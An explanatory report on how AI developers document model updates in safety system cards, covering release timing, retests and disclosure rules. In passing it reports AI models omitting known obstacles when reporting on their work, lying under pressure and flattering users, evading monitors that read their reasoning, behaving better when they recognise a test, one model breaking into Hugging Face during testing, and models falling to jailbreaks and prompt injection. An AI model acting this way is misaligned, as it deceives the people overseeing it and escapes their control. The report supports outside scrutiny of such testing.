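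Developers have good reasons to wait before publishing a full report. Google said it would use Carbon's limited release to gather feedback and "iterate on guardrails", so a full report on the first day would have described protections that Google was about to change. A few dozen vetted security teams also pose less risk than millions of unvetted users, and they get early access so that they can fix software before attackers have similar tools. Attackers could use detailed cyber results to learn what to look for while defenders are still working. A company facing a strict deadline might even skip the limited stage and release a model to everyone at once.

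However, vetting users does little to prevent harm that a model causes on its own, such as when an agent exceeds its permissions. A partner's account can also be stolen. People outside the programme have a stake in how well the model behaves, since partners may be using it on software they rely on. A government review helps, but the public doesn't see the results.

A "limited" release also has no natural limit on how long it lasts or how many people it includes. Thirteen days is short, but the same rule would allow a company to keep a model in limited release for a year, adding customers every month, without publishing anything. The company also has to actually vet users. Deep Think's API access in February was limited to selected users, but anyone who paid for AI Ultra could use it in the app, so Google couldn't have justified the missing results by calling the release limited.

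The compromise that would have suited Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short document first and a full one later, also works here. When outsiders first get access, a developer could say who has the model, which dangerous-capability tests are complete and whether the model crossed any threshold, and leave out details that would help attackers. The full report would be due the day the public gets access. OpenAI's two cards for GPT-5.6 show that this is practical.

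Google would have had little extra to prepare for Carbon. When it announced the model on 28 October, it published a comparison with competitors on 17 benchmarks, although almost nobody could use the model then.

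## What do OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they document an update?

Since late 2025, OpenAI has usually published safety results for a new GPT model on the day the model came out. The amount of new testing varies a good deal, because OpenAI carries over ratings and safeguards from earlier models. Anthropic at first published short addenda, but later moved to a full system card for each point release (a small step in version number, such as from 4 to 4.1). It also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases.

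### When OpenAI's documents came out

| Update | Reached users | Document published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model, changed for sensitive conversations | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 0 |
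| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

The one late document is an addendum about an update that had no version number. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress, and people used the updated model for 24 days before the company published any scores for it. OpenAI published the addendum alongside a blog post about the work, so it may have held the scores back until the post was ready. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, also under its old name, and published the results the same day.

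### What the 2025 addenda carried over

For the sensitive-conversations addendum, OpenAI reran its tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, image prompts and factual accuracy. Scores rose in 12 of the 13 content categories and fell in one, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. The largest gains were on the two new tests, which cover mental health and emotional reliance (an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). The emotional reliance score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

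OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the results probably overstate how much the update improved. Almost any different model will do better on cases chosen because one model got them wrong. The real improvement may still be large, but the higher scores are weak evidence of that.

The addendum has no results on biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI presumably assumed that training a model to respond with more care wouldn't make it more dangerous in those areas. That's a reasonable assumption, but OpenAI could have stated it in one sentence.

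OpenAI published the next addendum 16 days later, for two new models. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results from the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests, which had become part of the standard review before a release. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version of GPT-5 on every content test, but did slightly worse than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, sexual content and violent content. It was replacing the October version, which OpenAI had released 40 days earlier to help people in distress. OpenAI had written the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests for the same purpose.

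OpenAI also reported early results from A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions of a model, and these sometimes differed from the results of the prepared tests. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared conversations but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the second result. Both results can be right because the prepared conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and testers seed them with bad replies from older models. Real conversations rarely go so wrong, so small A/B tests have wide error bars. The prepared test is probably better for predicting what happens to someone in a crisis, and the A/B test for predicting what happens to most people.

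The GPT-5.1 addendum has one paragraph on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI kept GPT-5's High rating for biology and chemistry and the safeguards that go with it. Carrying over a High rating is fairly safe, because the strong protections stay in place whatever the new model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model has moved closer to Critical.

Carrying over a rating below High is riskier because a mistake would leave a dangerous model without the protections it needs. GPT-5 was below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, and OpenAI did run new tests in those two categories, using near-final checkpoints of the GPT-5.1 models (copies saved shortly before training ended). It reported that the models had no "plausible chance" of reaching High, a phrase from its own framework, but did not publish the scores.

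GPT-5.2 followed in December. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the company's approach to safeguards as "largely the same" as in the documents for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI had used almost the same words a month earlier. Both descriptions left room for differences, so a reader who wanted a full account of GPT-5.2's protections had to consult three documents and work out which parts of the older two still applied. OpenAI also changed what it called the GPT-5.1 document, from an addendum in November to a system card in December.

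### A fuller retest in August 2026

The document for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna contains much more new testing of dangerous capabilities than the GPT-5.1 addendum. OpenAI ran four biology tests tied to the High threshold. One has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Sol and Luna each scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the four tests. Neither did so on either of two further tests, which concern the design of new pathogens and are tied to the Critical threshold.

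OpenAI gave the new versions the same ratings as the July versions, but this time it based them on new evidence. That evidence includes tests for the next level up, so it also addresses the question that the GPT-5.1 addendum left open.

OpenAI measured safety at the lowest level of reasoning, because most people use the models that way, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. This is a sensible way to limit testing. But the same update gave paying subscribers a slider to choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, and if more reasoning makes its replies less safe in some category, the safety scores wouldn't show it.

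OpenAI mainly compared Sol and Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they were replacing in ChatGPT. Critics of the GPT-4.1 release had wanted this kind of comparison. Most of the differences in disallowed content were not statistically significant. The exceptions were gore for both models and sexual content for Sol. OpenAI said it uses an additional filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, so Sol's lower safety score on sexual content doesn't necessarily mean that users saw more of it.

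Sol also improved on a test of how well models support clinicians, scoring 54.0 compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Its rate of factual errors fell by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts.

OpenAI said it had put in place the same safeguards it described in the GPT-5.6 card in July, and readers had to go to that card for the details.

### GPT-6 Luna's three documents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both cost at most half as much as their predecessors and did better on benchmarks, though they remained weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens.

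OpenAI then published three safety documents covering Luna in 37 days. The first was an appendix added to the Astra card on release day. The second was the "October 2026 update" for Sol and Luna, dated 7 October. The third, on OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub, is an addendum for an update of 29 October. Its title refers to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card", but OpenAI had introduced Luna in the Astra appendix, so the title doesn't make clear which of the two earlier documents it amends.

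The alignment section of the October update includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. Neither the sensitive-conversations addendum nor the GPT-5.1 addendum includes anything comparable.

Adding material to an old card can make results harder to find. When OpenAI added the appendix on Sol and Luna, it had also changed some of its alignment tests, and it put the results of the new versions for Astra, its flagship, in that appendix. Someone looking for Astra's latest alignment scores would have had to look under the names of two cheaper models, though OpenAI did mention this in the change log and the main text. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores that day. It gave the reason in the log, but not the old scores.

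### A worked example: tests for teenagers

The October update includes tests for users under 18. To see what readers can learn from such scores, suppose a new model scored 0.90 on sexual content and its predecessor scored 0.98.

OpenAI's recent cards report the safe completion rate, the share of test cases in which the model's response and actions don't break OpenAI's safety policies. Those policies are stricter for teenagers than for adults. A score of 0.98 means 20 failures in 1,000 test cases, and a score of 0.90 means 100, so a new model that scored 0.90 would fail five times as often as a predecessor that scored 0.98.

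OpenAI takes these cases from some of its most challenging real conversations and includes deliberate attempts to get around the rules. In the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its under-18 test results don't estimate how often such failures happen in normal use. A failure rate of one in ten, for example, wouldn't mean that one in ten teenagers using the new model saw sexual content.

The number of test cases also matters. With 50 cases, the scores would mean five failures against one, a difference that chance could explain. With 500, they would mean 50 against 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. For a drop like this, a confidence interval would be more useful to readers than another decimal place.

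Filters might stop some of the bad replies before a teenager sees them. But if OpenAI tested Luna the same way as Astra, Luna's scores already include at least some of that protection. OpenAI tested Astra for users under 18 with its protections for that age group switched on, although it runs its general content tests without the safeguards that surround the model.

Only a test of GPT-6 Luna against the model it replaced could show whether the new Luna was safer for teenagers. Without those results, a parent or a company building a homework app could easily have concluded from other evidence that the new generation was safer across the board. In August, OpenAI had reported gains on sexual content in the under-18 tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, though none was statistically significant. In September, it reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. The new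 Luna's benchmark scores had also gone up.

Luna may also matter more to teenagers than its low price suggests. In August, OpenAI gave paying subscribers the updated Sol and gave free users a different default model, which by elimination appears to have been Luna. If GPT-6 Luna took over that role, it became the ChatGPT model that free users rely on most.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside group, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* on 7 October, the same day as OpenAI's update. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced a dedicated Teen mode on 18 August. They rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, although it continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

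The institute's most worrying finding was about ChatGPT's parental alerts, which are supposed to warn parents of dangerous conversations. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. A model's test scores can't measure this failure, because alerts can fail even if the model answers every message perfectly. OpenAI's August document mentions parental tools as one of its safeguards, but its under-18 scores are for the models' replies.

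### Addendum or full card?

OpenAI's framework has no rule on when an update needs a full system card and when an addendum is enough, so outsiders have to infer one from what the company does.

Neither the version number nor the improvement over the previous version explains whether OpenAI publishes an addendum or a full card. GPT-5.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra got addenda, while GPT-6.2 got a full card. Terra got an addendum even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* called it a "significant step up" from GPT-5.6 Terra and reported a gain of 15 percentage points on a benchmark of professional computer tasks.

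OpenAI probably writes a full card when a model goes beyond the strongest one it has already documented. Terra only matched Astra on that benchmark, at a tenth of the price per token, and OpenAI attached its addendum to the Astra card. GPT-5.1 had the same risk ratings as GPT-5. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its "new frontier model" and rated it High for AI self-improvement, a level that none of its previously released models had reached. This reading also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to publish its findings with each frontier model release.

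If that is right, OpenAI still compares a new model with the best one available, as it did for GPT-4.1, rather than with the model that customers are leaving. But it now publishes an addendum for a model behind the frontier, as it did in October 2026, whereas in April 2025 it published no safety documentation for one. The Terra addendum even covers prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), behaviour as an agent and users under 18. In one alignment test, the model works on difficult hacking problems while testers check whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a trap they have set for it.

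Specialised models fit the theory less well. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Cyber but an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life sciences variant. GPT-6 Cyber may have gone beyond Astra in its own field while Rosalind did not, or the two teams may just have chosen different titles. The Rosalind addendum is still detailed, with eight biology and chemistry evaluations, sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement, and an account of how OpenAI decides whom to trust with access.

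The label matters less to a reader than whether OpenAI reassessed the dangers that could have changed. OpenAI reassessed biology, the obvious worry, for Rosalind. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, it kept the old biology rating without reassessing it.

### The GPT-6.2 card and its critics

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November and published their system card the same day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The card covers the models' capabilities, their safeguards, how OpenAI uses them internally and the threats OpenAI considered. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

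Several of OpenAI's main findings were unfavourable. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both had also become easier to jailbreak in some tests. To compensate, OpenAI changed the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the self-improvement threshold "rather than dodging", and with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. Mowshowitz objected mostly to OpenAI's response to the findings, writing that the company did "not seem to have any plan to fix" the model's ability to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz also expected that reading a model's reasoning would soon be of little use where it matters most.

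Mowshowitz also questioned what it means when an update scores about the same as its predecessor, as both models did on most alignment tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can keep the same score while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Mowshowitz therefore took the flat scores as a sign that the alignment of OpenAI's models was getting worse.

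This is a problem for documenting an update by rerunning old tests, which assumes that a test measures the same thing each time. Suppose an old model behaves well in 95% of tests and 95% of real tasks. Its successor also behaves well in 95% of tests, but it recognises half of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It must then behave well in only 90% of the others, which are the better guide to real use. Its failure rate in those is double the old model's, even though the two models have the same overall score. Nobody knows whether the effect in GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly that large, but a table that compares two models can't rule it out.

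Tests also become less useful as models improve. In August, OpenAI reported that Sol and Luna did as well as earlier models on two older sets of prompt-injection attacks. In September, it dropped both sets from the Astra card because nearly all recent models get top marks on them. Dropping such tests is sound practice, but it makes models hard to compare across a long series of updates. OpenAI warns that scores in old cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless it has put them in the same table.

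### Anthropic's move away from addenda

In October 2024, Anthropic also released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the June model, though the new one could operate a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic published an addendum covering the upgraded model and a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic wrote another addendum in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1. Its scaling policy still used the "notably more capable" test, which compared the new model with Claude Opus 4, released in May. Eleven weeks of further work was well short of the six months that would have triggered a new assessment, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 didn't meet the test on effective compute either. It reran some evaluations anyway and kept the stricter protections it had introduced for Opus 4.

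The addendum went further than the policy required. The case also shows how the old rule was meant to work. Anthropic named the comparison model and the test it applied, so readers who disagreed could say which part they thought was wrong, even if they couldn't check the compute figure.

Anthropic then changed its practice and published full system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the autumn of 2025. It was still publishing them for point releases in November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A customer who wants to know about one of these models can start with one document, where a GPT-5.2 customer needed three. But full cards are long and repeat a lot that hasn't changed since the previous version, so the few findings that have changed can be hard to spot.

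Anthropic also revises cards after publishing them. ConductAtlas noticed a changelog in the Claude Sonnet 5 card in July 2026. Readers can at least see from it that the text has changed since launch day.

### Reporting by release or by calendar

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered a model the company had not released. If Anthropic published safety documents only when it released models, it would have published nothing about this one unless and until it was released.

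The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing was unreleased, so there was no launch to prompt a system card. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing. It later required encryption and constant monitoring for work with Astra, and paused any internal work that didn't comply. Readers of OpenAI's system cards learned about those controls in September, from the Astra card, because OpenAI was releasing Astra then. If OpenAI had kept Astra for its own staff, there would have been no release to prompt that card.

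Calendar reporting, by contrast, can miss models that are available only briefly. A Risk Report has to cover only the models available on its coverage date, and the next report can be six months away. GPT-5.1 replaced the October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model after 40 days. If OpenAI had followed Anthropic's schedule and withdrawn the old version at that point, that version might not have appeared in any report. All three of GPT-6 Luna's documents would have fitted between two reports.

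Risk Reports are also about catastrophic dangers such as weapons and sabotage. If a cheap model got worse at handling sexual content with teenagers, that would fall outside a Risk Report's scope, however promptly the report came out. Customers deciding this week whether to switch need launch-day results for ordinary harms as well as extreme ones.

Either approach can miss a slow decline unless the developer chooses its comparisons carefully. Suppose a model loses one point on a self-harm test in each of five updates, and each loss is too small to be statistically significant. The developer could truthfully report in every addendum that the new version performs comparably to the last one, even though the model ends up five points worse than it started. The GPT-5.1 addendum partly guards against this because it compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5. A developer could guard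 against it more thoroughly in a periodic report by testing every current model against the same old baseline, for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones.

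## How does practice compare across the industry?

OpenAI now usually documents a new model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic writes a full system card for each point release. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started later and has been slower. It published its first model card more than a month after releasing the model, along with a safety limit that its next model exceeded within a week.

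### xAI's first card

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. Researchers at rival companies complained publicly. According to the news site Futurism, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that publishing a card was customary, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that did so.

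Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak's employer, OpenAI, had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. But OpenAI had at least given a reason, which was that GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier. xAI couldn't have said the same of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, credits the model with "new state-of-the-art performance" and says that xAI's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities".

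On the same date, xAI (2025) issued its Risk Management Framework, which set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of lying on the MASK test had to be below 50%.

The framework also listed information that xAI "may" publish, including benchmark results for "relevant audiences" upon "new major releases". This is a weaker promise than any of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's because it covers only major releases, the audience need not be the public, and xAI could choose to share nothing.

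### The 50% limit on lying

MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation that pressures it to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors developers' safety practices, criticized the limit in a post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The post argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and reported that xAI had not replied to the criticism. The limit is also very loose, at one lie in every two questions. But anyone could check it against a published score, and most developers' frameworks don't include a limit that can be checked this way.

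Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above that limit, for a new, cheaper model designed for programming. xAI said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model posed a low risk overall because it was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area xAI had measured.

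The second argument is reasonable as applied to misuse. The model solved 22.5% of the challenges on a hacking test, about half of Grok 4's 43%. But xAI had adopted the MASK limit to address loss of control, and low scores on weapons knowledge don't show that a model is honest with the people supervising it.

The first argument conflicts with another passage in the same card, where xAI said it had run most of Grok 4's tests on the coding model because people could also use it as a general-purpose chat model. Yet xAI set aside the MASK result, arguing that few people would use the model that way. xAI also could have included an exception for coding models in its framework, which it had dated less than a week earlier, but it did not.

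Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent. The card's AgentDojo results support this. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions, and 26.9% of attacks succeeded. For a coding tool that reads other people's files, that success rate is probably more important than the MASK score.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information, a technology news site, that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI did not mention the limit, but it did publish the score, and outsiders found the violation only because of that. A developer that published no card would have avoided the criticism, so anyone grading companies on broken promises should also count missing documents.

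Grok Code Fast 1 may not have been the only model to fail xAI's condition on dishonesty. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in its catalogue of models for cloud customers, gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. Microsoft advises customers to keep reasoning on, but those who turn it off for speed get a model that would not have met the condition.

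| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | xAI's limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (new scoring) | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (new scoring) | None |

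### Grok 4.1: worse results in a short card

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is only six pages long, but it compares the update with Grok 4 on several tests, and some of the results were worse. Dishonesty rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Sycophancy, which here means accepting a wrong answer because the user suggested it, rose from 7% to 19% and 23%.

Grok 4.1 did worse on honesty and sycophancy than the model it replaced, but xAI showed this only in a table. In the text, xAI wrote that its honesty training had made Grok 4.1 less likely to lie, and made a similar claim about sycophancy. Both claims could be true if the model would have done even worse without the training, but someone who read only the text would have thought Grok 4.1 had improved on its predecessor.

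The 49% was also too close to the 50% limit to show that the model met it. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. Gallagher is right that the figure was just inside the limit, but mistakenly calls it an "honesty rate".

xAI used the card to correct its predecessors too. It had discovered that the refusal scores in earlier cards came only from English prompts, although the test set also included Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Grok 4's users had therefore been relying on results that covered one language out of six. The new multilingual scores can't be compared with the old ones, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether refusals got better or worse.

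The Grok 4.1 model card is dated 17 November 2025, but some people were already using the model by then. In its launch post, xAI described a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November, in which it gave preliminary builds to a growing share of users on its website, on X and in its apps, and compared them with the old model. Companies often test products this way, but Google labelled its early Gemini models "experimental", whereas these Grok users had no way of knowing that their model had changed. xAI says it tested Grok 4.1 before deployment but doesn't say whether that means before 1 November.

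### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6

| Model | First outside users | Date on the card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 34 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 16 |
| Grok 4.20 | By 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 28 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |

The dates for Grok 4.20 are the least certain. The March date comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a post by AI CERTs, a company that sells training courses. The post also reports that xAI was shipping a new point release every week. If so, developers had used several versions by the time xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and a single card could not have described them all.

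xAI revised its framework twice in this period. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December kept the MASK limit. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no MASK limit, and no numerical limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers either. Instead, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

The June version also says xAI "may" run smaller tests at certain points, such as "the release of an updated model", to decide whether it needs new protections or a revised evaluation report. This trigger doesn't depend on an increase in capability, so on paper it covers more updates than OpenAI's or Google's rules. But the tests are optional, and although xAI says it will document the results of its assessments, it doesn't promise to publish them.

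Grok 4.5 came out eight days after that framework took effect. By then SpaceX had acquired xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. The newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) gives the release date as 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model launched with no model card and no safety benchmarks. Consistent with that report, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. SpaceXAI couldn't have called this a limited release, since the card lists the model as available to users on every plan of the programming tool Cursor.

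The card says that SpaceXAI now tracks MASK as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a version of the test that no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible because a model that plays a liar at the user's request isn't deceiving anyone. But SpaceXAI changed the scoring and dropped the limit at nearly the same time. It didn't publish Grok 4.5's score under the old rules or Grok 4.1's under the new ones, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49% came from a more honest model.

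SpaceXAI issued a revised card six days later without listing the changes, some of which were important corrections. The first version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on a test of exploiting software flaws because the model had refused every task. The revision gives it 78.1%, measured without safeguards, which makes Grok 4.5's 80.4% look much less exceptional.

Other changes look like mistakes. Grok 4.5's score on a web-research test dropped from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the models' scores on an unrelated database test one page earlier, so somebody probably pasted them into the wrong chart. The card for the next model lists the original scores. A change log would have made the error easier to catch.

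The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), is the best of the series for readers interested in updates. Dated 12 August and revised on 17 August, it has a change log and compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 on nearly every safety test. Lower figures are better in every row below.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests the model complied with | 1.10% | 0.93% |
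| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that succeeded | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures in conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty, new scoring | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

All of these rates are low, but four of the six got worse. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many cases each test contained. If the self-harm test had 1,000 conversations, the difference would be about five failures against eight, which could be chance. With the same number of cases, StrongREJECT failures would have risen from about 15 to 39, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

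Like OpenAI's log for Astra, the change log omits the old results. It lists corrections to SpaceXAI's results on self-harm, MASK and two other tests without giving the original figures. The biology section also leaves out information needed to check a claim. SpaceXAI reports there that Grok 4.6 is below the "safety thresholds" in its framework, but the June framework contains no such numbers, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them. In August 2025, they could have quickly checked the equivalent claim about lying.

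### Meta and the developers that release weights

Meta's card for Llama 4 in 2025 was about as brief as the six-page one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan, and safety researchers criticised it too. Meta has since published much longer reports for its Muse Spark models. It also updates the models quickly. An index by Free Systems, the newsletter that published Campsie and colleagues' study, lists Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 and 1.3 in September. Meta probably published something about each version, but not necessarily a full safety report, because Free Systems also draws on launch pages.

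The same index includes DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Medium 3.5 from the French company Mistral. Rivals already treat some of these models as serious competition. SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with Kimi K3 on coding, office work and engineering, but not on any of its safety tests.

When a developer releases weights that anyone can download, users can retrain the model or remove its filters, so the developer's jailbreak scores apply only to the model as released. The developer also can't withdraw old versions. If DeepSeek fixed a dangerous flaw in an update, some people would still be running the flawed version on their own computers, and they would still need its model card.

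Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves. They can run the old and new versions side by side without being restricted by terms of service, and they know which version they have. This makes a missing model card less harmful than it would be for a closed model, provided that someone does the testing. Outside testing doesn't replace testing before release, because the weights are already public by the time an outsider finds a problem.

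### What the outside scorecards measure

The Midas Project's Watchtower covers model updates more closely than any other assessment. It tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and its staff sometimes ask the company questions, as they did about Gemini 3 Deep Think. Gallagher sorts the findings by whether a company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them. Several of the findings concern updates or variants, including Deep Think, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1.

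The main OpenAI case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

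Watchtower's method suits disputes like this one because it compares a specific promise with a specific release. But it gives no scores and collects only problems, so it can't show how often a company documents its updates properly. Companies that make precise promises are also the easiest to fault with this method. For example, xAI's June 2026 framework contains far fewer promises that Watchtower could check than its August 2025 framework.

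The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies as a whole in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek a D. One late card would barely affect these grades because they cover many other things, including governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

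The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, focuses more on disclosure. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and computing power. The average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

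That index scores each company's flagship model once a year, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released within a month of each other, each had their own safety results. Transparency also differs from safety testing at the frontier. IBM leads the index, but it doesn't build the most capable models and has less to report about dangerous capabilities.

Neither index measures delay. Measuring it would require recording when each version first reached users and when its first card appeared, and keeping copies of both pages. The xAI dates above show that this is feasible, but that the result depends on which date counts as the release. Grok 4.1's card was three days late counting from the end of the silent rollout and 16 days late counting from the beginning.

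### Why page counts mislead

In July 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, the one for GPT-5.6 was 77 and the one for Gemini 3 was 26. Google puts its full dangerous-capability results in separate reports, which aren't counted in the 26 pages, so these lengths don't reliably show how seriously each company takes safety.

Campsie and colleagues found that some cards focus on a model's performance and others on safety or the release decision, and that the number of tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. They describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, which overlooks the 28-page revised card for Grok 4.5.

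A longer card does not always report more safety testing. The Grok 4.5 card grew from 22 pages to 28 in six days without adding any new safety tests. Most of the added material covers benchmarks of coding, circuit design and 3D modelling. This is consistent with the card's primary purpose, which SpaceXAI says is to show customers where the model is most useful.

For someone deciding whether to accept an update, xAI's six-page card for Grok 4.1 was more informative than either version of the Grok 4.5 card. Its tables showed that the new model gave dishonest and flattering answers more often than the old one. The 28-page Grok 4.5 card includes no earlier Grok model in its tests of refusals, honesty, biology or hacking, so a customer can't tell from it whether the update made the model worse in any of these areas.

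## What have disclosure laws changed?

Before 2026, an American developer that updated a model without publishing safety documentation was at most breaking a voluntary promise. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety document for some releases and updates. The law sets a clear deadline, which most companies' own policies lack, but it largely lets developers decide which updates require a document.

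### What SB 53 requires

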